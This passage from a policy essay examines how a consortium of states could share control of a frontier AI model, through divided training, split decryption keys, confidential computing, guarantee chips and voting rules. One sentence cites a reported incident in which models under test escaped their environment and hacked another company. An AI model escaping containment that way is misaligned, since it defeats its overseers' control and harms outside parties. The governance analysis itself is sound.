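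But the model doesn't work without D's layers, so D could stop the run as easily as A could. D could also stop the finished model, as long as the layers remained divided. The others could retrain the missing tenth or ask D to leave a backup with them. If they could read the backup, though, they would no longer need D's consent to copy the whole model.

The countries could also keep two copies of the model, each split between two countries. A and D would share one, with A holding the first 80% of the layers and D the rest. B and C would share the other, with B holding the first 60% and C the rest. Each pair has 50,000 chips, and the pairs exchange their changes to the weights at intervals, as in DiLoCo. If any one site leaves, the other pair can continue training at half speed.

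| How the sites hold the model | Who can read all of it | If D leaves | If A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy at each site | Any one host | 90% of full speed | 60% of full speed |
| One copy divided among all four | Only all four together | The run stops | The run stops |
| Two copies, each divided between two sites | A with C, A with D, or B with C | 50% of full speed | 50% of full speed |

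With two divided copies, no country alone can read the model or stop the run. The system would be hard to build, because each pair needs a very fast link. The sites must also exchange changes layer by layer, because a coordinator that gathered all the weights to combine them could read the whole model. If D leaves, the partners must choose between leaving A's 40,000 chips idle and having C send A the missing layers, which would let A read everything.

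### Trading data centres for access

Middle powers could bargain with the United States instead of building their own model. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) still considers this their best option. Allies would host data centres for American companies and supply inputs that American AI needs, in return for commercial access to the models. If both sides depended on each other, cutting off an ally would also hurt the United States.

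Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, objects that such deals deepen dependence. An ally that gives its spare electricity to an American data centre has less for its own data centres, and every public service built on an American model makes a later cut-off more harmful.

Hosting the machines may give the ally less leverage than it seems to. Tan and colleagues discuss a huge AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi with American chips, and argue that American military power can deter the United Arab Emirates from cutting off access to the servers. Most middle powers could not deter a host this way if they put their own machines abroad, and they would be just as reluctant as the Emirates to seize American machines they hosted.

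In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) calls European wariness of dependence a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. She adds that the value of what Europe can offer depends partly on whether general-purpose or specialised models will earn most of the money. An ally negotiating today therefore doesn't know how strong its position will be when the deal comes up for renewal.

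The evidence so far favours Caffarra. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 without obtaining even an informal guarantee of access. Leicht concedes that no economic incentive truly binds an American administration as volatile as the current one. An access deal can still be worth having, because it brings better models now and costs much less than building them. But it is a weak access right if a letter from the Commerce Department can override it.

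### The price of doing without the United States

Leicht also works out what a serious alternative would take, and invites readers to treat his essay either as a plan or as proof that such an alternative would never work. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. He says he is no expert on chips and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude.

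The Blueprint's projection of $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 is much lower than Leicht's figure because it covers a single cluster, while Leicht also counts the chips needed for experiments and for the coding agents that would speed up the research. A Blackwell chip does the work of at least two H100s, so his project would need nearly twice the compute that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect in all of Europe by 2030. Raising the money is easier to imagine, since $125 billion a year is about half a percent of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he thinks most likely to join.

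He expects the US government to break up such a coalition by offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. To keep the others from leaving, he would have them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a way that a defector could not reverse. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights.

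This would make the project more stable but weaken each member's position inside it. A government that can't recover its contribution can't credibly threaten to leave when the others outvote it. The more tightly members bind themselves at the start, the more they need agreed voting rules and their own copies of the model, both of which the Blueprint leaves for later.

### Whether a slower model is worth having

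*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that middle powers will not win a race to build ever larger models and should compete on putting AI to use. The compute figures support this. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. It could bet on new methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and concentrate on reliability for sensitive uses such as government services. They also think it would produce useful research and skills even if it fell short.

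Yet they concede that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from the choice between dependency and weakness. This seems too strict for dependency, since a hospital that loses access to an American model could manage with a year-old one, provided it runs on local chips. The concession is more convincing for weakness, because an older model is much less help to an army or a cyber-defence agency whose opponent has the newest one.

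A partnership also has to offer its members more than the open models they can download for free. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that some open models were only three months behind the closed frontier in certain capabilities, but that open models in general were more than six months behind. A joint model that was a year behind would be a worse backup than these in most respects. The partnership's members would be paying for assurance that someone they trust will train the next version, since a foreign company can stop publishing its weights at any time.

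Member states would also be paying for a say in how the partnership's model is made. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to a foreign model gives a state no influence over its training, testing or pace of development. They cite an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company. A partnership could choose more cautious methods, though they accept that it would not automatically do so. Governments that joined because they feared falling behind might be just as tempted to hurry.

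## Split keys, sealed processors and jointly controlled chips

When members train full copies of a model at several sites, every host can read it. A treaty can forbid hosts from copying the weights but can't physically prevent it. Members can add technical protection by splitting the key that decrypts the stored weights, running the model on processors that hide it from the processors' owner, or building chips that follow rules the members set together. The tools for the first two are already on sale, but nobody has yet built the jointly controlled chips.

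### How to split a key

Shamir's method uses a random number to hide a secret one. Suppose states A, B and C want any two of them to be able to recover the secret, 7. They do arithmetic as if on a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 10 + 1 is 0. Any prime number larger than the secret would work in place of 11. A dealer picks the random number, say 3, and adds it to the secret once for A, twice for B and three times for C.

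| State | Sum | Piece |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 on the clock | 2 |
| C | 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 on the clock | 5 |

A and B can recover the secret together. B's piece minus A's is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on this clock, so the step is 3. Subtracting the step from A's piece gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. A and C can also recover it. Their pieces are two steps apart, and the difference is 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 on the clock, so one step is again 3.

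On its own, A knows only that the secret plus the step equals 10. The secret might be 7 with a step of 3, or 8 with a step of 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one step, and the dealer picked the step at random, so A learns nothing about the secret. The same holds for B and C, because 11 is prime. To require three states instead of two, the dealer uses two random numbers, and to require six, the dealer uses five.

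The key to an encrypted file is typically 32 bytes long, and each piece of a split key is about the same length. The members could split the weights with the same method, but each piece would have to be as large as the whole model. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Under the 6 of 9 rule in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the nine founders would store 18 terabytes in total and have to combine 12 of them to open the model. If they split the key, they need one encrypted copy of 2 terabytes, plus backups, and nine pieces that total less than 300 bytes.

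In the simplest version, the dealer knows the whole key during setup, which is a weakness. Some cryptographic methods let the holders create the pieces jointly, so that no one ever sees the whole key. Others let each holder do part of the decryption without handing over a piece.

Expelling a member is harder. The others can issue new pieces of the same key, but if enough people keep their old pieces, they can still restore the key. The safe course is to encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy every copy of the old file, although no member can prove to the others that it has destroyed its copies.

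Either kind of split, like the 6 of 9 rule, protects a model only while it is stored, because an ordinary AI chip can't run a model without readable weights.

### Running a model on a machine whose owner cannot read it

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with processor features that stop the machine's owner from reading data and weights while they are in use. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays the point that the technology separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In a shared data centre, the host would run the machines, the chipmaker would secure them, and the consortium would control the weights.

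Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works on current Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. A consortium that had split its key could use the same features as follows:

1. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program with a key that the machine's owner and operating system never receive.
2. As the program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
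3. The processor signs a statement of that fingerprint, and the AI chip signs one about its own settings. These signed statements are called attestation, and the signatures lead back to the manufacturers.
4. Each member compares the statements with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends its piece of the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.
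5. The program assembles the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The links between the processor and the AI chips carry only encrypted data.

The software needs as much scrutiny as the chip. If the members approve a program that contains a command to export the weights, it will pass every check, so they have to read the code of every version. If four of five members must approve a version, any two can hold up an urgent security fix.

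A host that cannot read the weights can still unplug the network cable. *PAL*M* (2026) uses these Intel and Nvidia features to let developers prove facts about their models, but it does not claim to protect against attacks that only stop the service.

### What the protection costs on AI chips

Asad and Grunseid ran models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and then off, and changed nothing else.

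| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a model of 229 billion weights on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10 to 13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30 to 40% |

The chips calculate as fast as before and use no more energy, but communication is slower. Each command that the processor sends to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because the system has to encrypt it. In one test, a simulated model needed 181 commands for each step of text generation, and the protection made it 2.4 times slower. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it was only 4% slower. Training slows down more because the eight chips constantly exchange results, and bundling commands does not reduce that traffic.

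The two authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, though they note that Nvidia has reported similarly small slowdowns for running models. They did not measure traffic between machines, and a frontier training run uses thousands of machines. If the slowdown were the same at that scale, a 100-day run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer.

Confidential computing also slows Nvidia's previous generation of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of speed, and the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle unprotected.

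### The host owns the building

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. It worked against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's system relies on those companies' processors to verify its AI chips, so the researchers could also defeat the chips' attestation, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported another physical attack on both companies' products.

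The chipmakers did not dispute the 2025 findings but replied that their products were never meant to resist this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD is not entirely consistent, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls a different physical attack out of scope but provides updates against it anyway.

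*TEE Anchor* (2026) finds that removing a main cause of the 2025 attacks would require changes to the processor hardware, so chips already installed will keep the weakness. The attacks also require physical access to the machine, which makes closely guarded data centres safer. This helps a hospital that fears thieves and trusts its cloud company, but it does little for a consortium that fears its host. If the machines are in State A, A's police can enter the building, and its government can probably put pressure on the guards.

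A related gap is that attestation verifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. A user could check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. Members of a consortium might verify a machine in the agreed hall but send their pieces of the key to another one elsewhere. Even if this happened only once, they could not take back the copy of the key.

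Part of the remedy is conventional physical security. Several members can post their own guards and technicians in the hall, watch it with cameras, and inspect the seals on the machines. This makes secret tampering much harder. It would not stop a host that sent in soldiers, but the members would know what had happened and could withhold their pieces of the key from the next model.

Tamper-resistant chips may also help. In November 2026 AMD announced such versions of some Versal processors, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD designed them for security-critical equipment, and they are not the large chips used to train frontier models.

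### Computing on weights that nobody opens

In principle, a model can run without anyone decrypting it, so the host could take the machine apart and find nothing it could read.

One way is to compute on the pieces of a split secret. Suppose A, B and C hold the pieces 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7. They also hold the pieces 7, 1 and 6 of a second secret, 2, which a dealer split using a step of 5. Each state adds its two pieces and gets 6, 3 and 0 on the clock. From the 6 and the 3, A and B can work out 9, the sum of the two secrets, without seeing either secret.

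Multiplication is harder because the states have to exchange messages. In the simplest version all three must take part, even though any two of them could open the secrets. Any one state could therefore stop the model by not sending its messages, so the members would be better protected against copying but somewhat less protected against disconnection.

This approach is still far too slow for large models, which need billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). In 2023 a system called PUMA, which shared a model of seven billion weights among three servers in a similar way, took about five minutes per token. An ordinary AI chip can run a model of that size thousands of times faster, producing tens of tokens a second. Part of the difference is due to PUMA running on general-purpose processors, and methods have improved since. But they would still need to become much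 faster before anyone could train a frontier model this way or offer one to the public.

Homomorphic encryption, the other main approach, lets a single host do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without having the key, so the parties don't need to exchange messages throughout. Each operation takes far more computation than it would on readable numbers, which again makes the method impractical at this scale. For now, both methods are better suited to small calculations, such as counting votes or comparing two lists.

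### Chips that keep to an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger seal and a way to govern what happens inside it. In this design, called flexHEG, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can also permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building the guarantee processor as a small separate chip or as part of another chip.

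In a verification-only version, the guarantee processor signs statements about what the AI chip has done, but gives nobody a new way to switch the chip off. If three devices contribute to a training run, they can add up their shares and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. The chip's owner decides whether to hand over the statement. If the owner refuses, the other parties can draw their own conclusions and respond, for example by ending their own compliance.

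An enforcing version blocks forbidden work. It might stop a training run at a certain size until the model had passed safety tests, or prevent weights from being sent to any chip without the same protection. This binds even a member that no longer cares what the others think, but it also gives power to whoever writes the rules.

For a smaller member, the most attractive use is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer could send its model to another state's sealed chips, where that state could use the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. They describe this access as irrevocable. If it worked, it would protect both the developer from copying and the user from disconnection, which no arrangement between states has yet done. But access is irrevocable only if the chips keep running, and if they need fresh permission every few months, whoever grants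 it can cut the user off.

### Who could change the rules or stop the chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out a basic procedure for the enforcing version. A few major states or blocs act as approvers, and the manufacturer builds their public keys into every guarantee processor. New rules take effect only when all the approvers have signed them. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip whose rules have expired locks down. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

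Suppose the five states A to E are the approvers. Any one of them can veto new rules. Any three can extend the current rules or, by refusing to extend them, stop every chip in the system. With only three approvers, two are enough to do either. That would be especially dangerous if one of the two had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since a shutdown would then hurt only the others.

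The approvers could let a single signature extend the rules, so that no group could gain leverage over the rest by refusing to sign. But then a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep extending the old ones on chips it had reported as lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which rules they are running, and having each approver sign with a device that numbers its signatures and cannot issue two conflicting ones. They leave the details of the device to further research.

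The approvers could also adopt rules by a *k* of *n* vote, in which some states might have more votes than others. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block a rule alone. Aarne and Petrie give this number as *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1.

Rules apply to every chip, but an operating licence lets an authority disable one owner's chips by declining to renew the licence. If a licence from any of the five states is enough, all five must refuse before a chip stops. If every licence needs all five signatures, any one state can stop any chip by withholding its signature.

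Aarne and Petrie consider two ways to limit the damage from a dispute:

- They would divide chips by purpose. A veto could apply to chips for research and training, while chips that run approved models for critical services would be exempt. A member could then block a new training run without shutting down anyone's hospitals.
- They would give each chip a permanent minimum that no later rule could remove. Small clusters could run anything, and every chip could run certain models that the approvers had once declared safe.

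The permanent minimum comes closest to a real access right, because it would survive the collapse of the agreement. It is also among the hardest parts to build. Nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it afterwards, and a model that seemed safe when the approvers signed might later prove unsafe.

### How a state could still leave

A state that makes its own AI chips could leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge even for the enforcing version. The other members would have time to react, since building up a large stock of chips takes years. A state that buys its chips abroad could not leave this way, so the agreement would bind the two kinds of member very unequally. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the best chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the members could deliberately keep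 it that way.

A member could also avoid these controls by using older chips. Most AI chips in use have no guarantee processor and will work for years. Members would have to register these chips and watch for secret stockpiles.

Leaving a verification-only agreement is easier, because a member can stop proving that it complies and immediately use all its chips for any purpose. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think it would probably be more stable, because the other members could respond just as quickly. If one state secretly broke the locks in an enforcing system, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and it could use its veto to block any change that would release them.

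They support this with a simple model of a race between two blocs. An agreement holds if

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1,

where *W* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *r* is the risk that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10%, breaking the agreement pays only when the chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, the figure drops to about 56%, and even a small head start might tempt a bloc to leave.

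These inputs are guesses. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe that destroys both sides, though most governments would presumably prefer to lose. Aarne and Petrie admit that this preference could make breaking the agreement more tempting than they estimate, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, based on published research. The ratings for the mechanisms that matter most here are below.

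| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Deployable now |
| Attestation built on commercial processors | Near-term |
| Attestation strong enough for a treaty | Requires research and development |
| flexHEG statements about a chip's use | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches and licences built into chips | Requires research and development |
| Several parties' signatures to start a training run | Speculative |

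Ansari found no prototype for joint control of training runs and no settled answer to basic questions, such as what happens when one signatory does not respond. This is awkward for consortia because the mechanisms that would do most to restrain a hostile partner are the least developed.

Ansari wrote in April that confidential computing on AI chips could not yet handle work spread across several chips, but Asad and Grunseid's tests in June used eight. Those eight chips were in one machine, which is far smaller than a training cluster.

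Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, members could start relying on them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI tools may shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would have to replace the old ones. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to use locks, seals and cameras instead, which a consortium could install much sooner.

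The seals' required strength depends on what they protect. Ansari argues that they need not be unbreakable, because a government laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips but not on thousands. It would be enough if tampering left traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. This is convincing for limits on training, because a state would have to tamper with many chips to break those limits on a large scale. It is much less convincing for model weights. Aarne and Petrie note that opening a single device may be enough to extract a model, and inspectors who found the broken seal a month later could not recover the copy.

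The same problem affects checks at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, but it would be 0.1% if there were only one. Their other proposed checks include testing every guarantee processor and assigning devices to buyers at random, so that a saboteur could not choose where a compromised device went.

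### Who holds the root keys

All these systems depend on top-level signing keys, called root keys, which in today's confidential computing belong to the manufacturers. A member that accepts a statement from an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip trusts both companies to guard their keys and to resist any government that demands a false signature. Both companies are American, so a consortium formed out of fear of American orders would be relying on American companies to confirm that its weights were safe. There is no public evidence that a government has demanded a false signature.

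Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' work either. Nvidia's system is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect, so Zhiyuan He, Yijun Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works for their paper *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) addresses the objection that one company or government could use control over chips to suppress competitors or political opponents. It proposes open standards for attestation and for the connections between components, so that independent manufacturers could make compatible guarantee processors. Revoking a licence or slowing a chip would need authorisation from several parties, and independent auditors could read a tamper-evident log of every such action. The powers would also lapse unless the parties renewed them.

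Gomes would let each manufacturer keep its internal design private and protect it with patents for a limited time, while Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source. An open standard lets a suspicious member switch suppliers, but an open design is worth more to it because it needs the design to search for a hidden weakness.

Aarne and Petrie also have a plan for blocs that do not trust each other's products. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, every device would contain both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%. It would also create a new danger by giving each bloc a veto, since either could stop the other's machines by building a processor that gave wrong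 answers on command.

Independent manufacturers will be hard to find for the AI chip itself, since TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. A guarantee processor should be simpler, so more factories could probably produce it. Someone still has to seal the two together and install the approvers' public keys, and a dishonest factory could install different keys. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep a representative of each major bloc in every factory involved and have a party other than the manufacturer test the finished processors.

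## What a veto costs in speed: the cases compared

Joint control of chips sacrifices some speed for protection, as do other ways of sharing AI infrastructure. The table compares these arrangements and lists one or two dated decisions for each case that has any.

| Case | Who can block | Who can disconnect a member or user | Who can read weights or data | How long a decision took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
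| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | The company or the US government | The company or the US government | The company | Hours to cut off users, 18 days to lift the controls |
| Intelsat, 1964 rules | The United States, and a united Europe on some matters | The committee, only for non-payment | Members could use the technical data, except on rockets | Six months to sign the first treaty, 27 to agree on the text of the second |
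| CERN | Eight of 23 members, on larger matters | Two thirds of the members | Anyone, since CERN must publish its results | 12 days to suspend Russia as an observer, nearly two years to decide to end cooperation |
| ITER | Any of seven members, on the largest matters | Nobody | Members, under licences to one another | Five months to back only the "overall approach" of a new schedule |
| EuroHPC | The EU, and states that pay enough | The Commission with half of the states | The host's administrators | Six months to adopt the gigafactory law, six more to open the call |
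| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg, over new hardware | Luxembourg, with two years' notice | Estonia, and Luxembourg if it broke the treaty and the files were readable | Seven months from memorandum to treaty |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States, or any four founders | Perhaps the American majority, and American law | Any six founders, and whoever runs the machines | None yet |
| Joint training with a full copy at each site | Founders have yet to decide | Whoever combines the updates | Any host | None yet |
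| Jointly controlled chips | Any approver, for new rules | A majority that lets the rules expire | Nobody, while the seals hold | None yet |

The fastest decision needed one signature, but the number of signatures doesn't explain the other times. CERN needed 16 of 23 states to agree and acted in 12 days. The EU's unanimous vote on the gigafactory law took two days of a six-month process. A high threshold adds little delay when the members already agree. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could act alone, yet he took 18 days to lift the June controls. The decisions also ranged from a letter to a treaty, so comparing their times doesn't measure how much delay a veto adds.

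### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain the trade-off in Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter on how people would choose voting rules for their own government. A member expects two costs from any rule. External costs are the harm it suffers from decisions that others make, and decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As the number who must agree rises towards the full membership, external costs fall to zero and decision costs climb. The best rule for that member is the one that makes the sum of the two costs lowest.

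They illustrate external costs with a town where anyone can order repairs to their own street at public expense, which leads to too many repairs. Something similar could happen with training runs. Suppose five states split every bill equally, each run costs 100, and each run benefits only the state that asks for it. Each state would then pay only 20 for its own run, so it would gain from requesting any run worth more than 20 to it, even one worth less than the full 100.

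- If any state can order a run alone, it pays 20, so it will order a run worth only 21 to it.
- If three must agree, A, B and C can approve one run for each of themselves. Each pays 60 in total, so a run worth 61 is enough. D and E also pay 60 each and get nothing.
- If four must agree, a run has to be worth more than 80 to its sponsor, and only one state pays for nothing.
- If all five must agree, each pays 100 for five runs, so only runs worth more than they cost go ahead.

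The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise slowly at first, then steeply, as more votes are required. When four of five votes are enough, the other states can usually proceed without one that demands too much, but under unanimity they need its vote. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the land-use rules, so an applicant needs 80% to consent. They consider this much easier than getting everyone's consent because no single owner is indispensable, but they give no measurements.

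In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) apply the same idea to states. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory, more because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests than because of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on a matter it cares about, but ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. They concede that it may be too unusual for governments to adopt soon.

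According to Forethought's summary, they also predict that states which care more about the future will accept weaker voting rules. A state that loses today's vote can hope to win later ones. Later votes matter less in an AI project if members expect the first very powerful model to give whoever controls it a lasting advantage.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory also assumes that members choose the rules without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society with lasting coalitions, one of which starts with a clear advantage. The assumption fits a shared AI project badly, because the host knows that it is the host and the United States knows that its companies own most of the chips. The theory is therefore a better guide to a rule's costs than to which rule states will choose.

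Charging users can replace some votes. If A must pay the full 100 for its own training run, it will order the run only when the run is worth that much to it, and the others need no veto to protect their money. EuroHPC comes close to this by dividing machine time according to contributions. Charging doesn't help when members are building one model together, because they still have to agree on what to train.

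### A vote among nine members

Suppose nine members vote independently on a proposal, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. The probability that all nine agree is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The probability that at least six agree, which is enough under a six-of-nine rule, is 99%. The other two columns of the table change one assumption each.

| Votes needed | Nine independent members | Three blocs of three | One member certain to refuse |
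|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 7 | 95% | 73% | 81% |
| 8 | 77% | 73% | 43% |
| 9 | 39% | 73% | 0% |

With these chances, if the members vote afresh at each meeting until the proposal passes, unanimity takes 2.6 meetings on average, while a six-of-nine majority almost always takes one. For a council that meets every six months, unanimity adds an average delay of more than nine months. The real delay could be longer, because a government that objects at one meeting will probably object at the next.

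In the second column, members vote in blocs, and each bloc agrees with a probability of 0.9. Bloc voting makes unanimity almost twice as likely, because it requires only three independent decisions to agree. But it makes approval less likely under a seven-of-nine rule, because a single bloc can now stop the proposal. If all nine members always voted alike, the probability of approval would be 90% under every rule.

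A change in a member's interests can unblock decisions even when the veto rule stays the same. After Britain's 1997 election, for example, the EU could go ahead with employment and social policies that the previous British government had blocked (Sommerer and Tallberg 2016, *Decision-Making in International Organizations*).

A member may also refuse something it wants in order to get paid for agreeing. Suppose a training run is worth 10 to each of the nine members. Under unanimity, one of them can demand nearly 80 before the other eight would rather have no run. If two members hold out for 50 each, they demand 100 in total from seven members who stand to gain only 70, and the run fails even though all nine would have benefited. Under a six-of-nine rule, the other seven can approve the run without them, and a threat to refuse works only if at least four members make it together.

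A member can also withhold its consent until it gets a concession on another matter. In March 2011 NATO, which decides by consensus, was preparing to take part in the military campaign in Libya. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recounts that France wanted political control of the campaign to stay outside NATO and Turkey wanted it inside. When France persisted, Turkey blocked the alliance's planning.

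Buchanan and Tullock suggest that members gain less from bargaining when each decision is small. Members could therefore approve a training run in stages, but this works only if each stage is useful by itself. If a half-trained model is worth little, a member that refuses the last stage can demand as much as it could have at the start, and by then the others have spent most of their money.

### What existing organisations do

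Blake and Payton recorded the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Of these, 118 gave each member an equal vote and decided by majority, 92 required unanimity, and 47 gave some members more votes than others. The remaining nine had not specified a rule when they began.

Small organisations were much more likely to require unanimity. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, the chance of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founders, 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty. A focus on security raises that chance by 48 percentage points, other things being equal. Being a bank or investment fund raises the chance of weighted votes by 76 percentage points. A shared AI project would have few founders and military importance, like a small security organisation, but would also depend on a few large investors, like a bank or investment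 fund. Existing practice therefore doesn't point to one obvious voting rule.

Blake and Payton recorded the voting rules that founders chose, not how long decisions took. For each organisation, they coded only the original rule for ordinary decisions in its highest body, so their data omit special rules for expelling members or amending the treaty. They found no voting rule for another 68 organisations.

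Sommerer and Tallberg come closer to measuring speed. They counted the decisions that 20 organisations made each year from 1980 to 2015. Organisations with more members or more divergent interests made fewer decisions, and the effect of divergent interests was stronger where decisions required unanimity. But the voting rule had no clear effect by itself, and a large membership reduced output more under majority voting than under unanimity, which is the opposite of what one would expect if vetoes were the main obstacle. The count gives trivial and major resolutions equal weight, so an organisation that made fewer but larger decisions would look less productive than it was.

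Forethought describes a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations. Delegates tended to rate their organisation as worse at solving problems if it decided by consensus. This fits the theory, but it rests on delegates' opinions of their own organisations. States may also insist on consensus where the problems are hardest, which would produce the same pattern even if consensus did no harm. Forethought's note relied partly on conversations with language models, so its account of the survey needs some caution.

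Many organisations seldom hold formal votes, but the voting rule still affects what they decide. Lockwood Payton argues that governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote", because each knows who would win a vote. The Inter-American Development Bank makes most of its decisions by consensus, yet Blake and Payton report that loan proposals there have not gone forward because they lacked the support to pass a vote.

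Governments may also have good reason to tolerate unanimity. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models countries that nobody can force to obey a decision, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of circumstances. If four states outvote A and order it to stop a model that is running on A's machines, the vote saves no time unless A complies. If anyone could build chips that reliably enforced the members' decisions, this argument for unanimity would be weaker.

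The right to leave can partly replace a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members could be outvoted. They see free exit as insurance for weak states. Free exit from an AI project is worth much more to a member that can take a copy of the model and run it at home.

### Four ways to soften the trade-off

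Founders can set different majorities for different decisions, so that routine business moves quickly and only serious matters need broad support. Members in the minority lose protection on everything in the routine category, so they will argue about which category a decision belongs in. Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, the chairman ruled on whether a matter was substantive, and overruling him took two thirds of the votes. This prevented endless disputes but gave the chairman considerable power.

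A high threshold can also preserve an unfair distribution of votes. Forethought notes that the International Monetary Fund needs 85% of the votes to change its members' shares and that only the United States can block such a change alone. Forethought thinks the United States has too many votes and China and Europe too few, but the 85% rule stops them from correcting this. The rule protects members that were powerful when the founders set the shares, at the expense of those that have grown since.

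Lowering the voting threshold after a deadline, as Intelsat's 60-day rule did, limits how long a minority can hold out. Suppose a decision needs eight of nine votes at first and six after 60 days. Two members can delay it, but after the deadline they need two more to stop it. Small minorities may lose protection even before the deadline, because a majority that knows it will win on day 61 has little reason to compromise on day 10. Short deadlines therefore suit purchases and budgets better than decisions that require members to take time to check the facts.

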